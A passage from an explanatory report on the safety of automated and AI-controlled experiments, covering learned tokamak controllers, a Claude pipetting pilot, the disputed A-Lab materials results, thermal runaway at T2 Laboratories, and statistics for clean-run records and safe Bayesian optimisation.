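where β is the predicted pressure in normalised units, *T* is the predicted likelihood of tearing and *k* is a threshold. With *k* = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, a likelihood of 0.49 scores 2 and a likelihood of 0.51 scores −0.01. The controller therefore had every reason to raise the pressure until the threshold was close, and then to stop.

Choosing actions with a predictor fitted to old records failed in the cooling example but worked here, possibly for two reasons. First, Seo and colleagues mention that DIII-D's control settings normally stay fixed during an experiment, according to a programme written beforehand. The state of the plasma at a given moment therefore influenced the recorded actions less than the vigour of a reaction influenced the chemists' use of ice. Second, the predictor received detailed profiles of the plasma, which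 probably cover much of what an operator would have reacted to. Neither point guarantees that the predictor had learned the effects of the actions correctly, and only a run on the machine could check that.

| Discharge | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, lower pressure (target 1.7) | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, higher pressure (target 2.3) | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
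| 193277 | Learned, *k* = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, *k* = 0.5 | Lasted to the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, *k* = 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end, with the predicted likelihood near 0.7 from 3.5 s |
| 193282 | Learned, with extra radio-frequency heating | Lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 s for an unrelated reason, disrupted later |

The controller failed at the most cautious of the three thresholds, *k* = 0.2, where it kept cutting the beam power. The predictor forecast the instability about 300 milliseconds ahead, and the controller tried to cut the power further. But the power was already at a minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma from dropping into a poorer mode of confinement, and that minimum had not existed in training. The forecast was correct, but the controller had learned no other response that it could still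 use. Each threshold had only one run, so chance could also explain some of the difference between them.

The rest of the evidence is encouraging but limited. Before the learned controller took over, every discharge in the session except the low-pressure one ended in a disruption, while only two did afterwards. However, Seo and colleagues counted a discharge in the earlier group if tearing began before the controller switched on, so the later group contains only plasmas that had reached the handover without tearing. They also report that discharge 193280 stayed just below its tearing threshold throughout, but that estimate comes from the same predictor used to train the controller, so the plasma's survival is stronger evidence.

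According to the predictor, more beam power reduces the likelihood of tearing in some plasma states. A simpler controller, based only on the association between high pressure and tearing, would lower the power whenever the predicted likelihood rose, which would make tearing more likely in those states.

### Fusion control since 2024

Learned control has since spread to more machines and more tasks, but it has not become routine. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), by the DeepMind and TCV groups, lists the weak points of the 2022 method, including persistent small errors and slow training for each new task. In simulation, the groups' revised version cut training time to a third or less and improved shape accuracy by up to 65%.

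In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers at the end of other scientists' experiments, when losing the plasma would matter little. In one early run, the network kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma was at a higher pressure than in the reference case, and the network was producing 15% less total coil current. Drawing on their understanding of why pressure pushes a plasma outwards, the team trained a second generation of controllers with a different treatment of pressure, and the best of these usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm.

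Xing, Ma and colleagues used a learned controller for vertical position in more than ten discharges on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). In the seven discharges they analysed in detail, it was typically within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target, about as accurate as the machine's PID controller, and it used the coils less. They had added a term from the PID formula that corrects accumulated error, because the simulator never matched the machine exactly. The plasma rotation controller in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) faced the same mismatch, and on the real machine it followed its targets but settled slightly off them.

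*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes shared software for running learned controllers on that tokamak. The software handles every step from raw measurements to commands, and researchers have used it for several kinds of controller, including one for tearing. Other work is at an earlier stage. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained one network to control a plasma's stored energy and magnetic field profile together, so far only in simulation. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping at TCV with a network built around the physics equations, but leaves routine use to future work.

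### Why these controllers could succeed

The speed of feedback matters most to whether control by learned patterns works. DIII-D's learned magnetic controller receives new measurements every 250 microseconds, so it can correct a slightly wrong command before the error grows. Each command only has to be roughly right, and the controller doesn't need an accurate forecast of the next second. Few steps in chemistry can be corrected this way. For example, measuring again quickly doesn't help a robot remove a reagent it added by mistake.

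The controllers also worked within a narrow range of conditions. Subbotin and colleagues trained separate networks for different reference plasmas and tied each to one coil wiring arrangement. They state that a network can operate outside its training conditions, but with less precision. Degrave and colleagues trained a new network for each type of experiment, with its own scoring criteria. A laboratory that wants one agent to handle any protocol a user types would need a controller with a much broader range.

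These systems also needed something to learn from. The one at TCV learned from a simulation built on equations, the one in DIII-D's tearing experiments from years of recorded discharges, and others, such as the one for QuEra's laser, from many harmless trials on the machine itself. A chemist trying a new reaction usually has none of these sources.

Finally, failures did little harm, though this depends on the size of the machine. A research discharge lasts seconds, and losing one mostly means losing the rest of that experiment. But Xing and colleagues warn that an uncontrolled vertical movement can put severe loads on the vessel of EXL-50U, and Seo and colleagues note that even a few disruptions could do irreversible damage inside ITER, the far larger tokamak under construction in France. Stopping early also carries risk, because operators have to bring the current down without setting off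 the instabilities they want to avoid. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) applied learned models to this phase in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*. A short record without damage at a small tokamak is therefore better evidence for the method in general than for its use at ITER, where rare failures would account for most of the harm.

### Foam at Genentech

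In a pilot in August 2026, Genentech researchers asked Claude to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common protein. The aim was to match a transfer that an expert had made on the same plate. The task involved no extreme temperatures or millisecond deadlines. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' own accounts by the software company noze, Claude arrived at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip and when it failed to detect liquid.

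Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, reports that Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures, so it kept retrying in the same well and made the foam worse. Bubbles change the volume a pipette draws up, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and spoil the final optical reading, so one physical cause can appear as several unrelated errors.

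Claude probably made this mistake because retrying is a good response to many faults. If a robot misses a tip, the second attempt starts from much the same situation as the first. The same is true of most software errors, which are common in the text that language models learn from. But every attempt changes a foaming liquid, so retrying affected the cause of the error.

An agent at Carnegie Mellon also repeated a failed step with different settings during the same preview, and there it worked. Its first dose-response curve was poor because the highest concentrations had saturated the reading. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the test again, this time with a good result. The retry worked because the agent used a fresh plate and the settings had caused the original problem.

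What Claude lacked is less clear. Once the researchers had explained the bubbles, it applied the explanation for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as a reusable instruction. This suggests that Claude had trouble connecting an error code to a physical event more than reasoning about foam. A pilot at Tetsuwan Scientific also suggests this. A camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent, and the system correctly proposed spinning the tube in a centrifuge, though *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* adds that a person had to carry the sample there and back. The Tetsuwan system had an image of the bubbles, while Claude at Genentech apparently had to infer them from error messages. But the two systems differ in other ways, and QuEra also found that Claude could not diagnose hardware faults in the company's laser.

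The saved instruction should prevent this mistake. It won't help with a precipitate that clogs the tip or a plate warped by heat, unless Claude draws the more general lesson that its own attempts can make a sample worse.

### Forty-one new materials

In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, a success rate of 71%. The robots had mixed and baked the powders as instructed, but researchers disputed what the resulting materials were.

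The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and form peaks at angles that depend on the spacing of the layers. Software compares the measured peaks with those it calculates for candidate structures, and adjusts the candidates until the two fit. This works well if the right structure is among the candidates, but otherwise the software can still return whichever wrong structure fits best.

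Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts on social media soon after publication, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others in a full reanalysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Its two main criticisms were that the automated fitting of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable and that the computer predictions behind the target list ignored disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real samples similar elements often share positions at random, and the resulting compound is often already known. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can have nearly the same strong peaks and differ only in faint ones.

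Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, conceded in an early reply that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. *Nature* later published a formal correction. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that the original authors used the correction to revise the paper's status and acknowledge its limitations.

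The reply is partly right, because running a furnace line for weeks with little human help was an achievement whatever the powders turned out to be. But the 71% success rate came from the automated analysis, and an analysis that accepts weak matches raises that rate. The laboratory also used its results to choose new recipes, and a false success ends the search for a better one. The laboratory's mistake resembles the one in Google's search for DNA strands, where a high reading came from the wrong kind of binding. Exposing it would have taken more than extra baking, and it would have helped to have a list of rival explanations that included the disordered compounds and someone or something to check the faint peaks.

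Da Silva and colleagues contrast the A-Lab with a mobile robot chemist that Burger and colleagues described in 2020. The robot searched on its own for better light-driven catalysts, while researchers set the boundaries of the search and interpreted the trends, and its results were reproducible. Part of the robot's advantage surely came from the type of question it was used to answer. A catalyst's activity can be measured fairly directly, whereas judging whether a compound is new requires comparing it with everything chemists have already made.

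### Habits in the reaction record

The A-Lab took its first recipes from models trained on published syntheses, and many chemical planning tools start from similar records. Those records cover what chemists chose to try, so they are a biased sample of what works.

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured bias in chemists' choices in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They studied metal oxides that chemists grow in hot water with amines, nitrogen compounds that steer how the crystal forms. In published crystal structures, 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the compounds. If each compound contains one amine, the popular amines appear on average about 18 times as often as the others. Distributions this uneven also arise when people copy each other's choices. Unpublished laboratory notebooks showed similar habits in the choice of reaction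 conditions.

To test whether popular choices were more successful, the team ran 548 experiments with randomly generated choices. Neither the popularity of an amine nor that of the reaction conditions correlated with whether a reaction worked, so the chemists had left large areas of workable chemistry unexplored.

A model fitted to such records has the same gaps. Published papers contain few failures, so a reagent that nobody has tried looks much like one that doesn't work. The model will tend to propose a familiar amine at a familiar temperature, and each success adds another familiar example to the record. Choosing experiments at random can help. Jia and colleagues showed that models trained on a smaller set of random experiments outperformed models trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

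Gaps in the record of past experiments can be a greater safety problem than the habits it reflects. If experienced chemists avoid a combination because it explodes, but nobody writes that down, a planner trained only on the record cannot distinguish that combination from one nobody has tried. Random experiments solve the problem for crystals grown in hot water, but they are too dangerous when an unrecorded combination might explode.

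### People make these mistakes too

The chemists in the study by Jia and colleagues were also following patterns. They used the amines that others had used, and their preferences had no bearing on success. People also misread X-ray patterns, and many students have made foam by pipetting too hard. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that AI control should be compared with the way a laboratory works now, including its failures, delays and 4 a.m. plate changes, rather than with an imaginary human who never errs.

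In fusion, learned controllers often perform better than conventional ones, or at least no worse. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 recent discharges at EXL-50U ended in a disruption, and that loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. The machine usually controls vertical position with a PID formula that engineers tuned by hand. The learned controller matched the formula's accuracy in a handful of tests, so it may not solve the problem, but the formula was far from perfect itself.

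The same paper cites a counterexample from JET, a large European tokamak. Over a decade, JET's researchers cut its disruption rate from about 15% to below 4% by studying what had caused earlier disruptions and changing how they ran the machine. A controller that stays below a tearing threshold may prevent the next disruption without revealing what caused earlier ones, and a black-box predictor gives engineers little information about what to redesign.

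None of these figures shows whether a chemistry laboratory run by software has more accidents than one run by people. That comparison would require accident rates for the same procedures, with the same definition of an accident and the same measure of exposure, such as hours worked or liquid transfers made. A robot logs every failed tip pickup, while a chemist who spills a little buffer wipes it up without reporting it, so a tally of recorded errors would make the robot look worse. Differences in the work can bias the comparison in the robot's favor. The Carnegie Mellon team used a dye instead of a real drug candidate, and a safe record with dye is little evidence of safety with solvents.

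One clear advantage of automation, which doesn't depend on causal understanding, is that a robot can work behind a closed door. A reaction that boils over may then ruin the equipment without burning anyone, so a laboratory could have more accidents after automating and still have fewer injuries.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now gets through its experimental cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that speed, its software would need an error rate below one hundredth of a person's to make fewer mistakes in a week. People also tend to make different mistakes from each other, and a colleague may notice them. If fifty laboratories install the same agent, and it repeatedly retries in the same well, the retries will produce more foam in all fifty laboratories.

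## Why do safe runs say little about dangerous ones?

Safe runs rarely enter the conditions in which things go wrong, so they give little information about those conditions. Even when conditions stay the same, ruling out a rare failure takes a very large number of safe runs. Chemists face both problems too, but unlike a model fitted only to past runs, they can use theory to reason about conditions they have never tried.

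### Where the data run out

Serious accidents are rare even across a whole country. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) cites an earlier count of 167 serious incidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, or about eight a year across many kinds of equipment. A single laboratory has far fewer to learn from. If one run in 10,000 ends in an accident, a log of 20,000 runs contains about two accidents, which may have nothing in common. At that rate, a model that always predicted "safe" would be right 99.99% of the time.

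*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the main difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to the same combination of rare dangerous events and widely varying situations that might lead to them. It finds similar problems in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

Careful operators make data on dangerous runs even scarcer, as the chemists in the cooling example did by icing nearly all the vigorous batches. Published papers leave out most failures, and patents generally describe how to make a substance but not the hazards. Accidents can also destroy records, as when the fire at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Florida, burned the documents on its later batches.

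### One reaction in two vessels

Suppose a reaction mixture gives off 10 watts of heat per litre at 20 °C, and its output doubles with every 10 °C rise (the numbers are invented). The doubling is a common rule of thumb that appears in the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014). The surroundings stay at 20 °C, and a small flask loses 2 watts per litre for each degree it is above that temperature.

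A vessel of the same shape but ten times wider has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface area, so it loses a tenth as much heat per litre.

| Temperature | Heat produced (W per litre) | Heat lost by the flask | Heat lost by the wide vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 40 °C | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| 50 °C | 80 | 60 | 6 |
| 60 °C | 160 | 80 | 8 |

The flask warms to 30 °C and stays there. If something heats it to 35 °C, it loses slightly more heat than it produces and cools back down. Above 40 °C, even the small flask would produce more heat than it loses and keep getting hotter. An operator who never lets it pass 35 °C will have no data on this runaway heating.

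The wide vessel has no steady temperature, so it heats until the reactants are used up. If the mixture stores heat about as well as water, the first rise of 10 °C takes about 54 minutes, and the next three rises of 10 °C take about 28, 14 and 7 minutes. For most of the first hour, the vessel is no hotter than the flasks get in normal use.

A surrogate model fitted only to the flasks has seen no sign of any of this. Vessel width is either missing from its inputs or has the same value in every run, so the model will probably predict 30 °C for the wide vessel too. Another thousand flask runs would not change that. (Whether the model would at least report high uncertainty depends on how it estimates uncertainty.)

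A heat balance predicts the runaway without any data from the wide vessel. If a vessel loses *k* watts per litre per degree, a steady temperature exists only if some temperature difference *d* satisfies

*kd* = 10 × 2^(*d*/10),

which is possible only when *k* is at least 1.88. The wide vessel's 0.2 is far too low. The calculation also shows that the flask, at 2, has very little margin. A flask 7% wider would run away, and so would the original one if the room were at 21 °C. Nobody could tell this from a thermometer holding steady at 30 °C.

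This is the standard theory of thermal runaway, which Nikolay Semenov and David Frank-Kamenetskii developed in the 1930s. As a mixture gets hotter, heat removal rises linearly while heat production rises exponentially. The tenfold difference in cooling is also realistic. Etchells's *Why Reactions Run Away* gives losses of 3 to 6 watts per kilogram per degree for laboratory glassware and about 0.5 for a 2,500-litre reactor. Reactions that seemed mild in the laboratory, and even needed heating there, have therefore become much hotter at full size.

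Danger thresholds measured in small tests don't reliably apply at plant scale either. Etchells describes an explosion involving a material that began to decompose at 270–299 °C in published laboratory tests. Investigators found that it would decompose at 153 °C at plant scale. A large vessel holds heat so well that even a decomposition too slow to notice in a small test can build up.

### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

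T2 made a petrol additive. One of its owners, a chemist, developed the process in a one-litre glass reactor and ran about 110 test batches in 2000 and 2001. The reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling, and he reported that the temperature never went above 193 °C.

The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. Its first batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly during one step, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction ran out of control in the fifth batch, and the tenth also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the cause. After batch 11 it told its investors that production had started successfully, and at batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third.

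On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the cooling failed and the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board then had the recipe tested in small sealed cells. The tests revealed a second, unintended reaction between the sodium and the solvent, which began above 199 °C and heated the mixture by about 1,300 °C per minute. The chemist's tests had stopped about 6 °C below that temperature.

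Two people with degrees in chemistry and chemical engineering had relied on safe runs in a small reactor, without using a learned model. Neither had worked with reactive processes before. A heat balance for the intended reaction would have shown them how much cooling they needed, but it would not have revealed the second reaction.

### What a clean record rules out

If conditions never change and each run independently has the same probability *p* of failing, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 3/*n*, so the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 clean runs, one can say only that the failure rate is probably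 below 1%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

The last three columns show how likely a system is to get that far without a failure, depending on its true failure rate:

| Clean runs | Upper limit (95%) | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% | 74% |
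| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 5% |

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) found this problem in robot skills, which had to pass a 100-run exam with no safety aborts, such as a dropped object. It then tested four skills close to the pass mark on 300 new runs each. All four completed the task 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a similar test for laboratories. A system that works under continuous human monitoring may start to work alone within set limits after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident, which the paper considers enough to "statistically validate" claims about its safety. Three hundred such operations would validate a failure rate below 1%. In a laboratory that does 50 runs a day, that could still mean a failure about every two days. This may be acceptable when a failure wastes a plate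 of reagent, but it is far too frequent when a failure can burst a vessel.

The proposal also does not specify what counts as an operation. At nearly one hardware operation a minute, AutoDNA would reach 300 in less than six hours. Those operations would share reagents, room and weather, so they would be far from independent.

A more useful part of the proposal returns the system to closer supervision after any incident until someone has found and fixed the root cause. At T2, this rule would have stopped production after the first batch.

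### When the conditions change

The 3/*n* rule limits the estimated failure rate only for the conditions tested. Based on T2's 110 test batches, the rule put the rate of dangerous overheating in the one-litre reactor below about 2.7%, but three of the first ten batches in the large reactor overheated.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a clean record still counts after conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has a clean record from winter, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. This estimate is deliberately cautious, but it is for a change that probably doesn't increase the danger. Moving to a larger reactor does increase it, and *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* notes that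 these laboratories are taking on more kinds of chemistry.

A defender of *Safe-SDL* could reply that autonomy is supposed to widen step by step, and that aviation works similarly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The tests only have to justify the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then help to justify the next six with a larger one.

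This is a good argument, but it depends on having other reasons to trust the design. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 300 clean runs, they should give the next 30 a 91% chance of all being clean, but the next 300 only a 50% chance. Someone who began with even odds that the system could not fail at all would give the next 300 a 99.8% chance. The difference comes entirely from what the two people believed before seeing the same 300 runs.

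*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such prior knowledge openly instead of relying on a cautious upper limit. That seems right if the knowledge has a sound basis. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites a conclusion from civil aviation in the 1990s that observed safe operation alone cannot justify substantial confidence in very high safety.

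### Near misses, harsher tests and physical theory

Near misses are one such source. They share causes with accidents and are more common, but do no harm. An automated laboratory can collect them easily because it can log every temperature, whether or not anyone thinks it important. Someone still has to act on the near misses. The supervisor of the T2 investigation told ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, that the company had failed to recognise the hazard "despite a number of near-misses".

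Near misses are much more useful for identifying a hazard than for estimating its risk. Suppose one run in 50 is a near miss, and one near miss in 200 turns into an accident. A laboratory that does 300 runs will see about six near misses, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often they happen. But if none of the six becomes an accident, the chance that a near miss turns into one could still be as high as 39%. To narrow that down, the laboratory would need many more near misses or an understanding of what stops them from getting worse.

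One harsh test can provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of ordinary runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the statistics for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour in AI models, and the same arithmetic applies to a reactor. If a dangerous system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, a single pass shifts the odds ninefold towards "safe". It takes about 4,400 ordinary trials without harm to shift the odds as much when the question is whether harm occurs once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000. But the test must distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. If safe systems failed it 85% of the time, a pass would shift the odds only 1.5-fold.

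For the two-vessel reaction, a suitable test is to insulate the small flask until it loses only 0.2 watts per litre per degree. It then heats up just as the wide vessel would, but with a thousandth of the energy. Chemists do this with adiabatic calorimeters, which HSE lists among the ways to study runaways, since trying an unknown reaction in a full-size reactor is not safe. After the T2 explosion, sealed-cell tests exposed a reaction that 110 ordinary test batches had not revealed. However, a harsh test covers only the failure that someone thought to provoke, so insulating the flask to simulate a loss of cooling doesn't show what would happen if a bottle were mislabelled.

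Physical theory applies most broadly, even to vessels that nobody has built yet. But a heat balance needs measured values and covers only the reactions someone has included. The Chemical Safety Board searched the literature on T2's process and found patents but no published information on its reactivity hazards. Even a language model trained on everything in print would therefore have had to work out the danger from general chemistry.

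Companies also neglect available theory. Etchells reports that when HSE inspectors surveyed 82 factories, fewer than half of the companies had clearly assessed the hazards of their reactions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes how a vent valve stuck closed in November 2024 on a reactor in Louisville, Kentucky, that was making a caramel colouring the plant produced routinely. Heat and pressure built up, the sugar ingredient decomposed faster and faster, and the reactor exploded, killing two people. Preventing the explosion would have required an emergency relief system four times larger.

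The plant's managers did not know that the ingredient could react in this way. The plant had obtained reactivity information about another of its products in 2012 but had since lost that knowledge. The model in a program running the reactor would also have omitted the decomposition unless someone had measured it and entered it. A laboratory that looks for new reactions will often have no such measurement, so it should run a small insulated test before the first large batch.

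## How far can uncertainty estimates keep a system out of danger?

Uncertainty estimates can keep a system close to conditions it has already measured. This protects a laboratory well if danger builds gradually and a sensor can track it. The protection is much weaker if danger starts abruptly, if conditions drift, or if the estimates depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

### Noise and ignorance

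A prediction can be uncertain because repeated measurements vary or because the model has no data near the setting in question. Suppose the temperature of a reaction varies between runs at the same setting with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Averaging 100 repeats gives the mean temperature at that setting to within about 0.1 °C. But the temperature of the next run is still uncertain by about 1 °C, and the repeats don't show what would happen at a very different setting.

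A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation, keeps noise and ignorance apart. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) specifies how closely the results at two settings should vary together. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, give the standard formulas for the predicted mean and variance at a new setting *x*:

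μ(*x*) = **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**y**

σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**k**

The list **y** contains the results so far, measured from their expected average. **K** contains the value of *k* for every pair of settings already tried, **k** contains the values of *k* between each of those settings and *x*, **I** is the identity matrix, and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. σ measures the model's uncertainty due to lack of data. If σ starts at 10 °C everywhere and the noise is 1 °C, one measurement cuts σ to about 1 °C at the measured setting. At a setting whose result has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, σ falls to 4.4 °C, and at a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 8.7 °C.

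Because the results **y** do not appear in the second formula, σ depends on where the laboratory has measured, not on what it found there. An alarming result changes the predicted mean but leaves σ unchanged, unless someone also refits *k*. If vessel width is not one of the model's inputs, the model treats a small flask and a vessel ten times wider as the same setting and gives both the same small σ.

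### Trying only settings that look safe

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation treats uncertainty as a reason to try a setting, because its rule favours a large μ + κσ. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, also uses uncertainty as a reason to stay away. For a limit on temperature, it works as follows:

1. People supply at least one setting that they know to be safe.
2. The program fits a Gaussian process to the temperatures measured so far and computes a pessimistic bound, μ + βσ, for every candidate setting.
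3. Candidates whose bound stays within the limit form the estimated safe set.
4. Within that set, the program marks settings that might turn out to be the best, and settings whose measurement might let it add new neighbours.
5. It tries the marked setting with the largest uncertainty, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

If the limit is 80 °C and β = 3, a setting with a predicted temperature of 70 °C and σ = 3 °C has a bound of 79 °C, so the program may try it. A second setting has a cooler prediction of 65 °C, but its σ of 6 °C puts the bound at 83 °C, so the program refuses it. If the first setting then behaves as predicted, and that measurement lowers σ at the second from 6 to 4 °C, the second setting's bound falls to 77 °C and it joins the safe set.

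The safe set can only grow outward from the starting points in this way, so SafeOpt will never reach the best settings if they lie on the far side of a dangerous region.

The bound also covers only the average result at a setting. If the true average is 79 °C and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C, about one run in six exceeds 80 °C. A laboratory that wants to keep every run below the limit therefore needs a margin for noise on top of β.

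### How large β has to be

If the model's assumptions hold and the bound is three standard deviations from the prediction, the average at a setting whose bound sits exactly on the limit has only a 0.13% chance of exceeding that limit. But SafeOpt often picks settings at the edge of the safe set, because the model is usually most uncertain there. In 100 trials at the edge, with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be 13%. With a bound of two standard deviations (β = 2), it would be 90%.

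A valid β has to cover all settings and all rounds at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use

β = *B* + (*R*/√λ) √(2 ln(det(**I** + **K**/λ)/δ)),

where δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts, *R* limits the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit. *B* is an upper limit on the norm of the true function, a number that grows with how sharply the function bends. They knew of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that had used a valid β. Published ones had set it to 2, 3 or 4.

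To see whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function, each time from a random safe starting point:

| How the program chose β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with the correct norm | 0 |
| From the formula, with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |

This test was demanding because the safety threshold lay only 0.2 standard deviations from the function's average, which made a large share of the settings unsafe. A laboratory whose usual settings are far from any limit would have fewer violations.

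The zero in the table was possible because the researchers had built the function and knew its norm. Nobody knows the norm for a real reaction. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that there is currently no way to derive a limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing a very high limit doesn't solve the problem, because it can make the uncertainty bounds so wide that the program never leaves its starting point.

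Their alternative replaces *B* with a limit on the slope. Suppose an engineer knows that the temperature rises by at most 2 °C for each extra millilitre per minute of feed, and that the thermometer is never off by more than 1 °C. After a reading of 70 °C, the true temperature is at most 71 °C, so the program can raise the feed by up to 4.5 millilitres per minute without passing 80 °C. If both figures are right, the temperature is certain, not just likely, to stay within the limit, and β no longer affects safety. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies the idea to tuning a vehicle's controller.

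A slope is easier to reason about than a norm, and engineers can sometimes work out a limit on it from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't safely find that limit by experiment, because they would have to try the settings where the function is steepest. The program's guarantee then comes from what people already knew about the mechanism.

### Limit violations on real machines

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. The program tuned two numbers in the drone's position controller, choosing among 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. An ordinary optimiser would have started with one of these, because the model was most uncertain there. SafeOpt, with β = 2, ran 30 experiments and never tried a setting below the safety threshold. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 clean runs are still compatible with a violation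 rate of about 10%. The researchers had made cautious assumptions about how quickly performance could change, which probably helped make up for the low β.

A harder test took place at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, on an accelerator whose proton beam carries more than a megawatt. Stray protons can damage the machine, so a protection system cuts the beam if a loss signal passes its limit. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted up to 16 magnets to reduce beam losses, subject to 224 limits. For comparison, they ran two standard search methods that ignore limits, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES.

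| Beam | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low intensity, 5 magnets | Safe variants, with a 10% margin | No violations |
| Low intensity, 5 magnets | The same approach without the safety rule | Beam shutdown at step 19 |
| Low intensity, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Violations at steps 2–4, beam shutdown at step 12 |
| Low intensity, 5 magnets | CMA-ES | Violation at step 12, no shutdown |
| Full intensity, 16 magnets | Safe, no margin, moving several magnets together | No shutdown in two runs |
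| Full intensity, 16 magnets | Safe, no margin, moving one magnet at a time | Beam shutdown, run ended after 110 steps |
| Full intensity, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Beam shutdown, run ended after 50 steps |

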